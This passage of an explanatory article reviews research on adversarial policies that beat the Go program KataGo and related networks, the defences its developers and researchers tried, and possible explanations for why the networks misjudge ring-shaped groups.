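The first tests of the method used opponents simple enough that the best possible result was known or could be estimated. Against poker players that followed a fixed habit, such as always calling, the method earned between 77% and 100% of that result. The next target was a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo extends. The attack won 90% of Go games when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

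The KataGo researchers estimate that this victim, with 800 visits, was at least as strong as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. This result is therefore less clear-cut than the one for KataGo, which lost even when it searched enough to play far better than any human. The KataGo researchers also blocked their own first successful attack and trained again, and they might never have found the cyclic attack otherwise.

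To find blunders, Lan and colleagues took positions from recorded games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and checked whether the program still chose a good move. The added stones are really on the board, so this isn't an observation perturbation.

To find such stones automatically, they used a strong program with 800 visits as an examiner. Let V(s) be the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning from position s, for the player whose turn it is. If s′ is the position after adding a stone without changing whose turn it is, the stone counts as meaningless when

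|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ η,

where η is a small threshold. The attack succeeds if the program plays well in the original position but chooses a move in the edited one that costs it much of its chance of winning. The examiner could make the same mistake as the program, so Lan and colleagues also had it evaluate the move that was best before the change.

With two added stones, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against networks without search. It also found a losing move by KataGo, searching with 50 visits, in 58% of the games taken from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. In one position, KataGo could have captured a large white group, but after the change it saved four of its own stones instead. Amateur players agreed that 90% of the examples they checked were obvious mistakes.

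An opponent can't carry out this attack in a real game, because adding one stone of each colour means choosing a move for the victim too. The KataGo researchers point out that anyone with that power could make the victim resign. They also note that KataGo's network receives the recent moves as input, so the edited record implies that KataGo has just chosen a seemingly poor move. The edited positions are therefore useful for finding errors, but they don't show that an opponent could produce those errors by playing. The cyclic adversary, by contrast, has to build its ring against KataGo's own moves.

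### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues set out to make a Go program robust, which they define in three ways.

*Human robustness* means that the program doesn't lose games a person could have saved. A program is not human-robust if an observer who knows everything about the game could choose a moment to hand control to a player of ordinary skill, and that player, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better from there.

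*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games against the victim while using no more compute per move than the victim does. For a 50% win rate, it can't exceed the compute used to train the victim, since a copy of the victim would win half the games. Experiments can only put an upper limit on it, because an attack that needs less compute may exist.

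*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's win rate improves as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the victim improves against a copy of itself that uses a fixed amount of search.

### Training KataGo on known rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. As online players found other kinds of ring, the developers added more positions, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. The added training worked against the original adversary, which won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network when the network used 32 visits.

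New adversaries still beat the networks trained this way. The compute shares in the table include the training of any earlier adversary that the attackers started from.

| KataGo network | Visits | Attack | Attacker's share of KataGo's training compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 13% | 65% |
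| December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 9% | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the *superko* rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

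KataGo's developer discusses this attack in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the study. Similar shapes occur fairly often in ordinary games, where they do no harm, and the choice of superko rule almost never affects the best move. The network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the developer changed the rule, so it had apparently not learned that the rule could matter there. The mistake plays out in only two or three moves, so search can correct it more easily than a misjudged ring.

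In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained an adversary that built larger, oblong rings and beat the May 2024 network. Starting from the adversary for the May 2023 network, they needed only about 290 more GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

At 65,536 visits, the May 2024 network lost twice as often as the December 2023 network, despite having trained on more rings. The two networks faced different adversaries, so this doesn't show that KataGo had become easier to attack. But the earlier network's 27% loss rate may reflect the particular adversary it faced more than the network's safety.

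### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried to anticipate new attacks by training a victim and an adversary in turn, starting with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, the victim trained until its win rate stopped rising. It played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. The adversary then trained against the improved victim.

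Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. The victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, although these adversaries played very poor Go. The adversary from the last round, which trained for longer than the others, won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training this adversary took 26% as much compute as training the victim.

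A real attacker probably wouldn't have the eight intermediate victims to train against, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary directly against the final victim, again starting from the early version that hadn't learned to use rings. The new adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the victim's compute. It used another new form of the cyclic attack, with an elongated ring and many stones that the opponent could capture on the next move.

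More search protected this victim much better than it had protected the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the new adversary won only 4% of games, while the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended network. Training the new adversary to win at 1,024 visits instead of 256 took slightly more than four times the compute, and its progress then stalled. A third adversary, trained from the finished cyclic adversary, won 91% of games at 512 visits but also failed at high visit counts.

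The defence also weakened the program's ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the undefended June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defended network.

### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

The open programs that shared this weakness all used convolutional networks, and the closed ones probably did too. Each convolutional layer updates a point using only that point and those nearby, so information takes many layers to cross the board. KataGo can also summarise the whole board within a layer, but its developer suggested that the network might still judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large rings. A transformer could avoid this because attention lets every point use information from every other point in a single layer.

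Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of neural network designed for images, to play Go by self-play from scratch. With 32,768 search visits per move, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary had never trained against the transformer but still won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings of stones even on an 11-by-11 board.

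The fine-tuning for this attack took about 410 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the 563 used to train the transformer it targeted. The experiment shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. But a much larger transformer, or one trained for as long as KataGo, might do better.

Combining convolutional and transformer blocks in one network may help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which three of the ten were transformer blocks. Each network played the original cyclic adversary 720 times, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. However, they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and the other defences failed that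 test.

### What the defences gained

Defending against a known attack took relatively little compute. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. The defences also made a program that searches a lot harder to attack. Against a version of KataGo that had trained on rings, none of the new adversaries matched the original adversary's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits.

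None of the defended programs is human-robust. An amateur could stop the cyclic attacks almost every time by capturing the group inside the ring, and could stop the gift attack by not giving the stones away. Pelrine could still carry out several of the attacks by hand. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a game from March 2024 in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 network when it played without search.

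The gain in robustness, measured by the compute needed to train an adversary, depends on how much the victim searches. At 512 visits, a new adversary beat the nine-round victim after training with about half the share of the victim's compute that the original attack had needed. At 4,096 visits, the same adversary almost always lost. Winning half the games required the adversary from the nine-round training, which had used 26% of the victim's compute.

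Giving the defended programs more search at inference time also had mixed results. It worked fairly well against the gift attack and the new adversary from the nine-round experiment. Against the strongest adversaries, it helped much less than it would have against a copy of the same program.

### Is self-play the cause?

After the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues came to suspect that self-play was the cause. In self-play, a program's opponent evaluates positions the same way it does, so the program could settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on groups that form a ring.

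Wu gave a more specific explanation in an interview with Go Magic. Players often judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning it won't keep the group alive. This rule can fail for a group that loops back on itself, because two eyes that look false can make such a group safe. Such groups are rare in training games, so the network probably applies patterns from ordinary groups to positions where they don't work.

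The effect of adding examples supports this explanation. According to Wu, KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong.

But self-play can't be the whole cause. Ju and colleagues trained their networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play, and the convolutional network still lost 70% of its games from positions with rings. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples may matter more than who played the games.

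Training on many examples hasn't been enough, because rings take so many forms, differing in size, in their eyes and liberties, and in whether they are racing to capture another group. People usually understand the idea after a few examples. KataGo's developer thinks that what the network learns about ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over well to rings, so each adversary can find some combination that training has missed. A different source of training games might therefore reduce the problem without solving it.

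The best test of whether self-play causes the weakness would be to train an equally strong Go program without ordinary self-play and then attack it. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that train against a population of strategies, and DeepNash, which approximates a Nash equilibrium in the board game Stratego. They tested neither on Go, and they do not rule out that the weakness comes from deep learning more generally.

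### KataGo networks from 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network is the most recent version of KataGo in these attacks, and there appears to be no published test of a 2025 or 2026 network against a newly trained adversary. The program has changed considerably since May 2024. According to KataGo's training log, the first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026, and self-play began switching to transformers on 25 August. The log describes the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones, but reports no tests against adversaries.

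These networks have been developed much further than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, so they may handle rings better. In an undated interview, Wu still considered the underlying problem unsolved and expected that some unusual combinations of ring and surrounding groups would continue to beat the network.
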